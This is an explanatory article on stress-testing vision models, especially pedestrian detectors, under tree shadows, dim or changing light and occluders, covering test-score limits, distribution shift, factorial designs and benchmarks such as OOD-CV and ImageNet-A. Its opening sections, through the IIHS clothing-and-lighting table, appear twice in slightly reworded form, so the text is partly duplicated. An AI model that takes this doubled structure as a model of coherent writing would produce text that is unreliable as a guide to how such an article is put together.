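# Testing Vision Models with Shadows, Changing Light and Occluders

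## Why an ordinary test score can hide failures

A vision model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image or a video and returns a label, boxes around objects, an answer in words or a movement for a robot. Its developers normally judge it by how often it is right on a collection of test images. Robustness testing adds images in which someone has deliberately changed the scene (the light, a shadow, an object standing in the way) without changing the right answer. If the model does worse on those images, it depends on something that should make no difference to the task.

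A pedestrian detector is a model meant to draw a box around every person in view of a car's camera. Suppose one found 95% of the pedestrians in its official test, and it finds nearly everyone on an open street at noon. At five in the afternoon, the low sun casts the shadows of a row of trees across the same street, and the wind moves them over the road and the people crossing it. A human driver still sees those people easily. Whether the 95% figure holds for the detector in these conditions depends on which images were in the test, and the figure alone doesn't show that.

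### What the score measures

Developers train a model on images labelled with the right answers (the training data), adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They keep some labelled images out of training as a held-out test set. The model's accuracy on this set, meaning the share of its outputs that are right, serves as an estimate of its accuracy on new images. Detectors need further measures because they can also draw boxes where there is no object, but held-out images are still used to estimate how they will perform on new ones.

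Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that logic out. For a model $f$ and a test set $S$ of images $x$ with right answers $y$, the test error is

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is one minus this. What a user cares about is $L_D(f)$, the chance of an error on a fresh image from $D$, the whole population that $S$ samples. With 10,000 test images, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about one percentage point at most, at 95% confidence. That is a tight estimate, and it is an estimate for $D$ only.

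For pedestrian detectors, $D$ has often contained only daytime images. *TJU-DHD* (2020), which introduced a larger dataset, lists two established pedestrian benchmarks, Caltech and CityPersons, as daytime only, so a detector can rank first on CityPersons without being tested on night images. Night images are in separate datasets such as NightOwls, which contains only night and dawn images according to *Pedestrian Detection by Exemplar-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2021).

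Even when a test set includes the hard condition, the average score can hide failures on it. In a hypothetical test, 95 of every 100 images show open streets at noon and the model gets 98% of those right, while the other five show moving tree shadows and it gets half of those right. Its overall accuracy is 95.6%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, reported a real case in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Jessica Cicchino studied nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, comparing identical vehicles with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. For the nearly 650 crashes where Cicchino also knew the lighting, the odds of a crash were 32% lower with the system in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no lower on unlit roads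 at night. Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Those figures describe whole cars, including their radar, brakes and drivers, so they don't isolate the vision model's performance. They are also old. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) repeated a 2019 night-time track test with four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, and collision avoidance rose from 0% to 60%.

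### When the images change and the right answers do not

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in a test or in use. It comes in several forms, and which one is present matters a good deal for test design.

$P(x)$ is how often each kind of image appears, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the rule that connects an image to its right answer. Going from noon light to tree shadows changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, because a person with stripes of shadow across the chest is still a person. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If a city decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, the streets look the same, but a detector that correctly ignored scooter riders is now wrong to ignore them. This is concept shift, and making the detector robust to shadows would not help. The mix of answers can also change, as when a stadium empties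 and a street that usually holds two people holds fifty.

Tests with shadows, light and occluders are meant to create covariate shift, in which the images change but the way to label them correctly does not. But if a shadow is so dark that nobody could see the person in it, the right answer has in effect changed too, and missing the person is no longer evidence against the model.

A nuisance factor is a property of the scene that changes the image but not the right answer. Which properties count depends on the task. Lighting is a nuisance factor for a pedestrian detector, but a program that sets a camera's exposure has to measure it.

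### How a scene becomes an image

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about robot scenes, sum up image formation as

$$I = \mathcal{F}(M, V, L, G).$$

The image $I$ depends on the surface materials ($M$), the camera viewpoint ($V$), the lighting ($L$) and the scene geometry ($G$), which includes what stands in front of what. The detector receives only $I$ and has to infer one part of $G$ from it, namely whether a person is there and where. This is hard because very different scenes can produce nearly the same pixels.

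The formula abbreviates the rendering equation of computer graphics:

$$L_o(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i)\, \max(0, \omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n})\, d\omega_i.$$

The light that leaves a surface point $\mathbf{x}$ towards the camera (direction $\omega_o$) is a sum over all directions $\omega_i$ from which light arrives. Each contribution multiplies the incoming light $L_i$ by how strongly the material reflects it towards the camera, $f_r$, and by a factor that shrinks as the angle between $\omega_i$ and the direction the surface faces, $\mathbf{n}$, grows. A tree between the sun and the road removes the sun's part of the sum. Light from the rest of the sky still reaches the road, so the shadow is dark but not black.

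For most purposes, a simpler model of brightness is enough. Wandell (2025), in *Seeing*, a textbook draft on human vision and imaging, gives the brightness of an image point as illumination times reflectance, $I(x) = E(x)\,R(x)$. Say the sun delivers 100 units of light, of which 20 reach the ground in a tree's shadow. Grey pavement that reflects 30% has brightness 30 in the sun and 6 in the shadow. A dark coat that reflects 6% also has brightness 6 in the sun, so you can't tell it from the shaded pavement by the brightness of a single pixel. Wandell says human vision relies on ratios between neighbouring points. Inside a smooth shadow, neighbouring points have nearly the same illumination, so it cancels out of the ratio. At the shadow's border their illumination differs, so it doesn't cancel and the method fails.

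A shadow's border is an edge that belongs to no object. *RINDNet* (Pu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the vision scientist David Marr's list of four causes of edges: changes in surface reflectance, illumination, surface direction, or depth. The outline of a pedestrian is mostly a depth edge, while the rim of a shadow is an illumination edge. Both appear in the image as similar steps in brightness, so shadows add extra edges for a detector that has learned to recognise people from such steps, and a shadow falling across a body can cut its outline in two. Local cues only partly separate the two kinds of edge. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* (DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly 70% accuracy from contrast alone on a large hand-labelled collection.

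Dim light causes failures in a different way, by shrinking the difference in brightness between an object and its background. If the dark coat, which reflects 6% of the light, is in front of a doorway that reflects 4%, the two differ by 2 units of brightness in the sun but by only 0.01 under half a unit of light. A camera adds noise and rounds brightness to a limited number of levels. Once the difference is smaller than the noise and the gap between levels, no later processing can recover it from that image.

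It would be convenient if more light then always meant better detection. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a track test at 25 mph in which only the lighting and the clothes of an adult-sized dummy varied. These are the average speed reductions of two of the cars on low beams:

| Car and clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
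| Honda CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With black clothing, the results follow the expected pattern. With white clothing, the Honda did worse at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda did slightly worse with each increase in light. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped short of the dummy in every run but one. In the formula, $L$ and $M$ interact, in ways that differ between systems. Three cars are a small sample, and IIHS could not explain the failures in runs with the strips, but I doubt anyone would have predicted this table from a daytime rating.

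## Why an ordinary test score can hide failures

A vision model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image or a video and returns a label, a set of boxes around objects, an answer in words or a movement for a robot. Its developers normally judge it by measuring how often it is right on a collection of test images. Robustness testing adds images in which someone has deliberately changed the scene (the light, a shadow, an object standing in the way) without changing the right answer. If the model does worse on those images, it depends on something that should not matter to the task.

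A pedestrian detector is a model that draws a box around every person in view of a car's camera. At noon on an open street, it finds nearly everyone. At five in the afternoon, the low sun casts the shadows of a row of trees across the same street, and the wind moves these dark bands over the road and the people crossing it. A human driver still sees those people easily. Suppose the detector found 95% of the pedestrians in its official test. Whether that score holds for the street at five o'clock depends on which images were in the test, and the score alone doesn't show that.

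### What the score measures

Developers train a model on images labelled with the right answers (the training data), adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They keep other labelled images back as a held-out test set. Because the model was not trained on these images, its accuracy on them (the share of outputs that are right) serves as an estimate of its accuracy on new images. Detectors need further measures because they can also draw boxes where there is no object, but the logic is the same.

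Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that logic out. For a model $f$ and a test set $S$ of images $x$ with right answers $y$, the test error is

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is one minus this. What a user cares about is $L_D(f)$, the chance of an error on a fresh image from $D$, the whole population that $S$ samples. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval around the measured accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. That is a tight estimate, and it is an estimate for $D$ only.

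For pedestrian detectors, $D$ has often contained only daytime images. *TJU-DHD* (2020) lists two established pedestrian benchmarks, Caltech and CityPersons, as daytime only. Night images are in separate datasets such as NightOwls, which contains only night and dawn images according to *Pedestrian Detection by Exemplar-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2021). A detector can therefore rank first on CityPersons without being tested on night images.

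Even when a test set includes a hard condition, the average score can hide failures on it. For example, if 95 of every 100 images showed open streets at noon and a model got 98% of those right, but it got only half right of the other five, which showed moving tree shadows, its overall accuracy would still be 95.6%. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, describes a real case. Jessica Cicchino studied nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, comparing identical vehicles with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. In the nearly 650 crashes for which she had lighting details, the odds of a crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no lower on unlit roads at night. Three-quarters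 of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Those figures cover whole cars, including their radar, brakes and drivers, so they don't isolate the vision model. They are also old. The motoring association AAA has since repeated its 2019 night-time track test with four cars from model years 2024 and 2025. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports 60% collision avoidance, up from 0% in 2019.

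### When the images change and the right answers do not

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in testing or use. It has several forms, and which one is present matters a good deal for test design.

Let $P(x)$ be how often each kind of image appears and $P(y \mid x)$ be the rule that connects an image to its right answer. Moving from noon light to tree shadows changes $P(x)$ but not the rule, because a person with stripes of shadow across the chest is still a person. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If a city decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, $P(y \mid x)$ changes even though the streets look the same. A detector that was right not to label a scooter rider as a pedestrian is now wrong about the same picture. This is concept shift, and making the detector robust to shadows would not help. The mix of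 answers can also change, as when a stadium empties and a street that usually holds two people holds fifty.

Tests with shadows, light and occluders are meant to produce covariate shift, where the images change but the right answers don't. They fail to do this if, for example, the tester makes a shadow so black that nobody could see the person in it. The right answer has then in effect changed too, so a wrong output is no longer evidence against the model.

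A nuisance factor is a property of the scene that changes the image but not the right answer. Which properties count depends on the task. Lighting is a nuisance factor for a pedestrian detector, but not for a program that sets a camera's exposure, because that program has to measure the light.

### How a scene becomes an image

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about robot scenes, sum up image formation as

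$$I = \mathcal{F}(M, V, L, G).$$

The image $I$ depends on the surface materials ($M$), the camera viewpoint ($V$), the lighting ($L$) and the scene geometry ($G$), including which objects are in front of others. The detector receives only $I$ and must infer one part of $G$: whether a person is there, and where. This is hard because very different scenes can produce nearly the same pixels.

The formula abbreviates the rendering equation of computer graphics:

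$$L_o(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i)\, \max(0, \omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n})\, d\omega_i.$$

The light leaving a surface point $\mathbf{x}$ towards the camera (direction $\omega_o$) is a sum over all directions $\omega_i$ from which light arrives. Each term multiplies the incoming light $L_i$ by how strongly the material reflects it towards the camera, $f_r$, and by a factor that shrinks as the angle between the incoming light and the direction the surface faces, $\mathbf{n}$, grows. A tree between the sun and the road removes the sun's contribution. Light from the rest of the sky still reaches the road, so the shadow is dark but not black.

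A simplified model of brightness is enough for most purposes. Wandell (2025), in *Seeing*, a textbook chapter on human vision, gives the brightness of an image point as illumination times reflectance, $I(x) = E(x)\,R(x)$. Suppose 100 units of light reach a surface in the sun and 20 reach one in a tree's shadow. Grey pavement that reflects 30% has brightness 30 in the sun and 6 in the shadow. A dark coat that reflects 6% also has brightness 6 in the sun, so a single pixel is not enough to distinguish it from the shadowed pavement. According to Wandell, human vision relies on brightness ratios between neighbouring points. Inside a smooth shadow, neighbouring points receive nearly the same illumination, so it cancels out of the ratio. This method fails at the shadow's border, where the illumination differs between neighbours.

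A shadow's border is an edge that belongs to no object. *RINDNet* (Pu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the vision scientist David Marr's list of four ways an edge can arise: a change in surface reflectance, in illumination, in the direction a surface faces, or in depth. A pedestrian's outline is mostly a depth edge, while a shadow's border is an illumination edge. Both appear as similar steps in brightness, so a detector that relies on such steps to find people picks up extra ones from shadows, and a shadow falling across a body can cut its outline in two. Local cues can partly separate the two kinds of edge. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* (DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly 70% accuracy from contrast alone.

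Dim light causes failures in a different way, by shrinking the difference in brightness between an object and its background. Suppose the dark coat, which reflects 6% of the light, is in front of a doorway that reflects 4%. In the sun the two differ by 2 units of brightness, but under half a unit of light they differ by 0.01. A camera adds noise and rounds brightness to a limited number of levels. Once the difference is smaller than the noise and the gap between levels, no later processing can recover it from that image.

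It would be convenient if more light then always meant better detection. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a track test at 25 mph that varied the lighting and the clothes of an adult-sized dummy. These are the average speed reductions of two of the cars on low beams:

| Car and clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
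| Honda CR-V, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With black clothing, the results followed the expected pattern. With white clothing, the Honda did worse at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda did slightly worse with each increase in light. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped short of the dummy in every run but one. In the formula, $L$ and $M$ interact, and the interaction differs between systems. Three cars are a small sample, and IIHS could not explain the failures that occurred with the strips, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the results in this table from a daytime rating.

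An occluder, an object that hides part or all of what the model must perceive, changes $G$. A van parked in front of a pedestrian hides the pedestrian's legs and adds its own colours to the image. It also adds a strong depth edge where the van ends and the coat begins, which is a real object boundary but not part of the pedestrian's shape. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates occlusion by things in the scene from occlusion by other pedestrians. This distinction makes sense because a second pedestrian adds arms and legs, which are excellent evidence for a person but don't belong to the pedestrian being hidden.

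How well a model detects a pedestrian depends on how much of the body is hidden and which part. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), detections fell significantly for pedestrians who were more than half hidden. Some models, particularly fast ones that locate and classify in a single pass, also produced many false alarms as occlusion increased. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on street images with annotated body joints and found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or the head.

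### Staying the same and being right

Suppose a tester photographs the same street scene without a tree shadow ($x$) and with it ($x'$), and the right answer $y$ is the same for both. A detector $f$ is invariant to the shadow if its output does not change, $f(x') = f(x)$, and accurate on the changed image if its output is right, $f(x') = y$. The tester needs to check both, because a detector that never reports anybody is invariant to any change in the image but misses every pedestrian.

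*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes two types of test. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on images from a changed distribution. A contrastive evaluation checks whether a model's output changes within a set made up of a base image and modified versions of it. Averages alone can hide such changes. If a model gets 90 of 100 scenes right without a shadow and 90 right with it, these may be the same 90 scenes, or the model may have lost ten and gained ten others. In the second case, the shadow changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the scenes, but the accuracy drop (accuracy on the ordinary images minus accuracy on the changed ones) is still zero.

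A weak model can also show a small drop because it has little accuracy to lose. When Wu and colleagues edited images to make them physically harder, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 9.9% for the InternVL3.5 models and from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models. Ranking by the drop would favor InternVL3.5, even though it is right only about a quarter as often as Qwen3.6 on the harder images.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

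In 2019, Recht and colleagues showed that even a small shift in the test images could lower the accuracy of the image classifiers of the time, though they had set out to study a different problem. Researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning models against the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two standard benchmarks for sorting images into categories, and the models were suspected of having adapted to those particular images. To check, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling instructions.

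Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error was far too small to account for this. Adaptation to the old test images fitted badly too, because it predicts that later, more heavily tuned models gain little on the new images, and the reverse happened. On ImageNet the results followed the line

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%,$$

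so each point of progress on the old set was worth slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. From one pool of candidates, they drew three correctly labelled test sets that differed in average selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agreed that an image showed its category. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower at an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93.

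Later work attributes part of the 11.7-point drop to how the new test set was built and scored. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that with only about ten annotators per image, a mediocre picture can get eight or nine votes by luck. The new candidate pool probably held more mediocre pictures than ImageNet did, so matching on votes let in worse images. After they measured again with 40 annotators and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop to scoring. Many images show several objects, and a model is marked wrong if it names one that is present but is not the official label. The new set seems to contain more such images, and across 315 models the gap shrank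 substantially once every valid label counted. The raw drop is well supported, and *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found the same 11 to 14 points for models that had learned their image features without labels.

Researchers argued for five years over one accuracy drop because nobody knew which property of the images had changed. Recht and colleagues could only list candidates, such as object size or unusual poses. A test that changes only the shadow in a scene avoids most of that argument.

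The best ordinary score may not be enough to choose a model, even when the ranking is stable, because models with nearly the same score can perform differently under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one standard classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All 50 reached about 75.9% accuracy, with a spread of roughly a tenth of a point, but their accuracy varied more under distribution shift. Training had led, more or less arbitrarily, to different solutions that were indistinguishable on the ordinary test. This is compatible with the stable ranking because Recht and colleagues compared models of very different quality under a mild, general shift, while D'Amour and colleagues compared equally accurate models on tests that probe specific weaknesses.

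### What counts as a stress test

A stress test runs a model under conditions beyond the usual ones but within what its developers intend it to handle. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) defines stress-test images for vision models as ones that differ visibly from the ordinary test set but stay within the model's domain and keep their label. Applying this definition requires a written statement of what the model is for. Tree shadows are a fair stress test for a detector meant for daytime streets, but thermal images taken at midnight are fair only if the maker has promised that the detector can handle them.

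Sivakumar and colleagues also show that recent models still fail on many images. Their program edits an image's caption, generates new pictures from it, uses an object detector to confirm that the labelled object is still there, and keeps the picture that a weaker model handles worst. It repeats this for up to three rounds. Accuracy fell by about 45% in image classification and about 23% in answering questions about images. Because the program selects for difficult pictures, these drops are larger than an ordinary sample of unusual pictures would give. A fixed set of tree-shadow images would not give the failure rate on a real street either, because that rate depends on how often low sun, trees and wind occur together there.

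## Choosing what to vary and checking that the test is fair

A robustness test starts with a claim that the results could prove wrong. For the pedestrian detector, one such claim is that, on daytime streets with people 10 to 50 metres away, the share of pedestrians it finds is at most three percentage points lower when tree shadows fall across them than when they stand in plain sun. This claim specifies the model's task, the change in conditions, the measurement and how large a drop counts as failure. "The detector is robust to shadows" is too vague to test because almost any result is compatible with it.

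Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, argue that people who test vision models should change images to test specific hypotheses, as psychologists do. Most comparisons of models with human vision only record answers to natural photographs, where several cues point to the same answer, so a model that recognises objects by texture can agree with a person who recognises them by shape. *MindSet* provides image sets designed to test specific hypotheses, based on 30 psychological findings. For occlusion, it includes simple shapes in three versions: whole, partly covered by another shape, and "notched", with a piece cut out so that what remains looks much like the visible part of the covered shape. If a model fails on both covered and notched shapes, the missing piece is the likely cause, but if it fails only on the covered ones, the occluder is probably misleading it.

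### Fixing the reference set, the factors and the levels

The reference set contains the ordinary images that the tester compares with the harder ones. For the shadow claim, these would be sunlit street scenes in which nothing shades or hides the pedestrian. The shifted set contains images in which the tester has deliberately changed a nuisance factor, and it should match the reference set in everything else. If the reference images come from Munich and the shadow images from Madrid, the accuracy drop reflects the change of city as well as the shadows. A paired test avoids this problem by including every scene in both sets.

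"Lighting" is too broad to be one factor. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of robustness tests for robot-control models, has separate settings for the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces and the presence of shadows. The shadow setting turns the simulated shadows of the robot arm and the objects on or off.

When testers can't set the factors, they can still label them separately. *GAP-GDRNet* (2026), which presents a system for working out a spacecraft's position and orientation from one image, labels shadow separately from overall illumination because a shadowed image can still be weakly, normally or strongly lit. The system beat an older one by 4.3 points on shadowed images and 5.0 points on heavily occluded ones. Those gains can't be added together, because the same image can belong to both groups. If the shadowed images also happen to be dimmer or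 more occluded than the rest, part of the "shadow" result comes from those differences. Testers can avoid this problem when they are able to set the factors themselves.

Each factor then needs severity levels, which are fixed steps in how strong the change is. It helps if the levels measure a quantity in the scene, such as the share of the body that is hidden or the ratio of the light inside a shadow to the light outside it. Levels of different factors are not automatically comparable. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), on training robots from demonstrations, orders its levels by intended severity within each factor and warns that level 3 lighting may not be as hard as a level 3 distractor. If a model's performance drops more under one than the other, that therefore doesn't establish which factor it handles better.

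The tester should settle these choices before seeing any model's results. Otherwise, they could easily darken the shadows until a rival's model fails, or stop just before their own does. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026), for example, divides its 12 visual settings into four for calibration, two for validation and six for the final test, and fixes every choice before the final test begins.

### One factor or several

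Suppose a tester renders 200 street scenes in four versions each, with the tree shadow on or off and with or without a parked van in front of the pedestrian's legs. The share of pedestrians that the detector finds might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No van | Van hides the legs |
|---|---|---|
| No tree shadow | 95% | 83% |
| Tree shadow | 91% | 68% |

A single-factor design changes one thing at a time, so it would produce every figure here except the 68%. The shadow alone lowers the score by 4 points and the van alone lowers it by 12, so anyone with only those results might guess that the two together would lower it by 16, to 79%. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels, and here it shows that the two together lower the score by 27 points, to 68%. Whether the extra 11 points are more than chance depends on the number of scenes.

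The grid makes sense only if the two factors change independently, which takes care in a physical scene. A van casts its own shadow, so adding the van can also change the light on the pedestrian. The van can also hide the part of the body where the tree's shadow fell, leaving less visible shadow in the combined version than in the version without the van. The tester could keep the tree's shadow on the pedestrian's chest, which stays visible in all four versions, and place the van so that its shadow falls away from the pedestrian.

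A full grid of four factors at four levels each already has $4^4 = 256$ combinations. *It's Not Just More Demos* has four such factors but uses only 16 single-factor conditions and six chosen combinations. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, first varies each visual factor alone while holding the others at a baseline value (red for colour, for instance), then tests combinations of the factors that did significant harm. This saves a lot of work, but it would miss two factors that are harmful only together.

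Synthetic images make larger grids practical. The 23,040 images in *Seeing Is Not Addressing* cover every combination of 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, each rendered in 24 ways. Every shape appears equally often with every hue and pattern, so a model can't use colour to predict shape. The pedestrian test needs the same balance, because if most of the shaded pedestrians also wore dark coats, the coats could cause the misses. But the 24 renderings change pose, viewpoint, light, background and material together, so they show whether a model works under varied conditions in general but can't separate the effect of light from that of viewpoint.

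### Changing one factor in real photographs

Real photographs have no settings for changing one factor at a time, so Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to find photographs that differed from their training images in only one factor. They trained models on 8,532 ordinary images of ten kinds of rigid object, such as cars and motorbikes, and kept 2,133 similar images as a reference set. They then searched the internet for pictures in which the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings (called context), or the weather, was unusual, using terms such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". After discarding pictures with several unusual factors, they had 2,632, about 52 per factor and class. Three annotators also removed training images that looked too much like the test images. Labelling the new pictures took more than 650 hours.

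These are the accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with and without AugMix, a training method that blends each image with heavily altered copies of itself:

| Training | Reference | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| With AugMix | 87.6% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 75.2% |

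The standard model lost 16.0 points of accuracy under unusual weather and only 6.5 under unusual context. AugMix, a form of data augmentation, alters training images to make them more varied. Zhao and colleagues call the effect of augmentation marginal. That slightly understates the effect of AugMix, which added about six points under unusual texture and weather, but nothing for shape or pose. The researchers attribute this to augmentation mostly changing how an image looks and leaving the object's geometry alone. Even with AugMix, accuracy under unusual weather stayed 12.4 points below accuracy on the reference set.

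None of the five factors is shadow, lighting or occlusion, but bad weather can involve all three. Snowfall, for example, dims the light, lowers the contrast and covers parts of a car. The 16.0 points can't be divided among those causes, so AugMix's gain under unusual weather is weak evidence that it would help with tree shadows.

The results also depend on the task. The detector Faster R-CNN lost 37 points on its detection score under unusual context, while the classifier lost 6.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detectors rely heavily on context and the classifier doesn't. Part of the difference may arise because they cropped the images around the object before giving them to the classifier, which removed much of the context.

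Zhao and colleagues also tested combinations of factors. Unusual pose alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 11.4 points, unusual context alone by 6.5, and both together by 24.5, which is more than the sum. They report this amplification for all three of their tasks, but their detection figures are less consistent. Context lowered the detection score by 37.0 points, pose by 10.2 and both by 46.5, which is about the sum. None of these comparisons is paired, so some of the difference may come from the particular photographs. With 52 images per factor and class, one photograph changes the accuracy for its class by almost two points.

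### Keeping the images a model gets wrong

Single-factor tests find only the weaknesses the tester thought to look for. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) instead used a model's mistakes to choose the images. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on users' labels. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the set varied, they allowed at most 15 images for each kind of mistake, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx. Graduate students then selected clear images by hand.

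The resulting 7,500 photographs are called ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually classify at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these classes correctly. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the students' accuracy at roughly 90%. Covering random patches of the training images raised the model's accuracy only to 4.4%, although this might be expected to help with hidden objects.

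That was the situation from 2019 to 2021. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a large model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for the students. Smaller and older classifiers still do badly. Those that Sivakumar and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 27%.

### Generating images and selecting the hardest

Sivakumar and colleagues' caption-editing method, the Goldilocks Zone, creates hard images instead of searching for them. For classification, it starts from a bare caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, which add another object or creature, or change the setting or a visual property of the dragonfly. A smaller language model then scores each edited caption for perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and the program discards captions that score above a threshold. The remaining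 captions go to the image generator and the object detector, and a ResNet-50, the weaker model, picks the hardest picture. The next round starts from that picture's caption.

After three rounds of edits, one caption described a dragonfly against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, on a porcelain teacup. The perplexity filter is meant to keep the edits plausible, but it checks only the wording, so a well-formed caption can pass even if the scene it describes would never occur. For a street detector, a person would also have to review the captions.

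For question answering, Sivakumar and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a physical object and that at least eight of ten people had originally answered the same way. They left out questions about colours, rooms, sides, times and counts, because the edits could change the correct answers.

Classification accuracy fell further with each round of edits. In one comparison of four ImageNet classifiers, the mean was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Adding another object or creature to the scene lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the main object's appearance.

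### Why selected failures give no failure rate

If a tester keeps only the photographs that a model fails on, the model's accuracy on them is zero, whether it failed on 1% or 50% of the original set. Nobody can calculate how common the failures are from the remaining photographs alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs for ImageNet-A and kept 80, about one in a thousand. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the students picked the final 80 from those. Even the 11% that passed the first filter is not the failure rate of a dragonfly classifier in use, because the filter required failure on all ten crops, some of the users' labels may have been wrong, and people upload their better photographs.

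Picking the worst of several candidates has a similar effect. Suppose each of ten generated pictures has an independent 10% chance of fooling a classifier. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, so a tester who always keeps the worst picture would measure a failure rate of about 65% for a model that fails on 10% of pictures.

There is good evidence that images selected because one model fails on them are also hard for other models. DenseNet-121 had no part in filtering ImageNet-A, yet its accuracy on it was only about 2%. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated their search with six selecting models, and each time the resulting images lowered the accuracy of the other models. For 569 images, the version containing a hot-air balloon was the hardest for all six models. Three further models not used in the selection were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on those versions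 than on other edits of the same pictures.

Selection is worth using because it finds weaknesses that many models share. But a shared failure can still be rare in practice. For example, every classifier might miss a dragonfly next to a hot-air balloon, and cameras will rarely film that scene.

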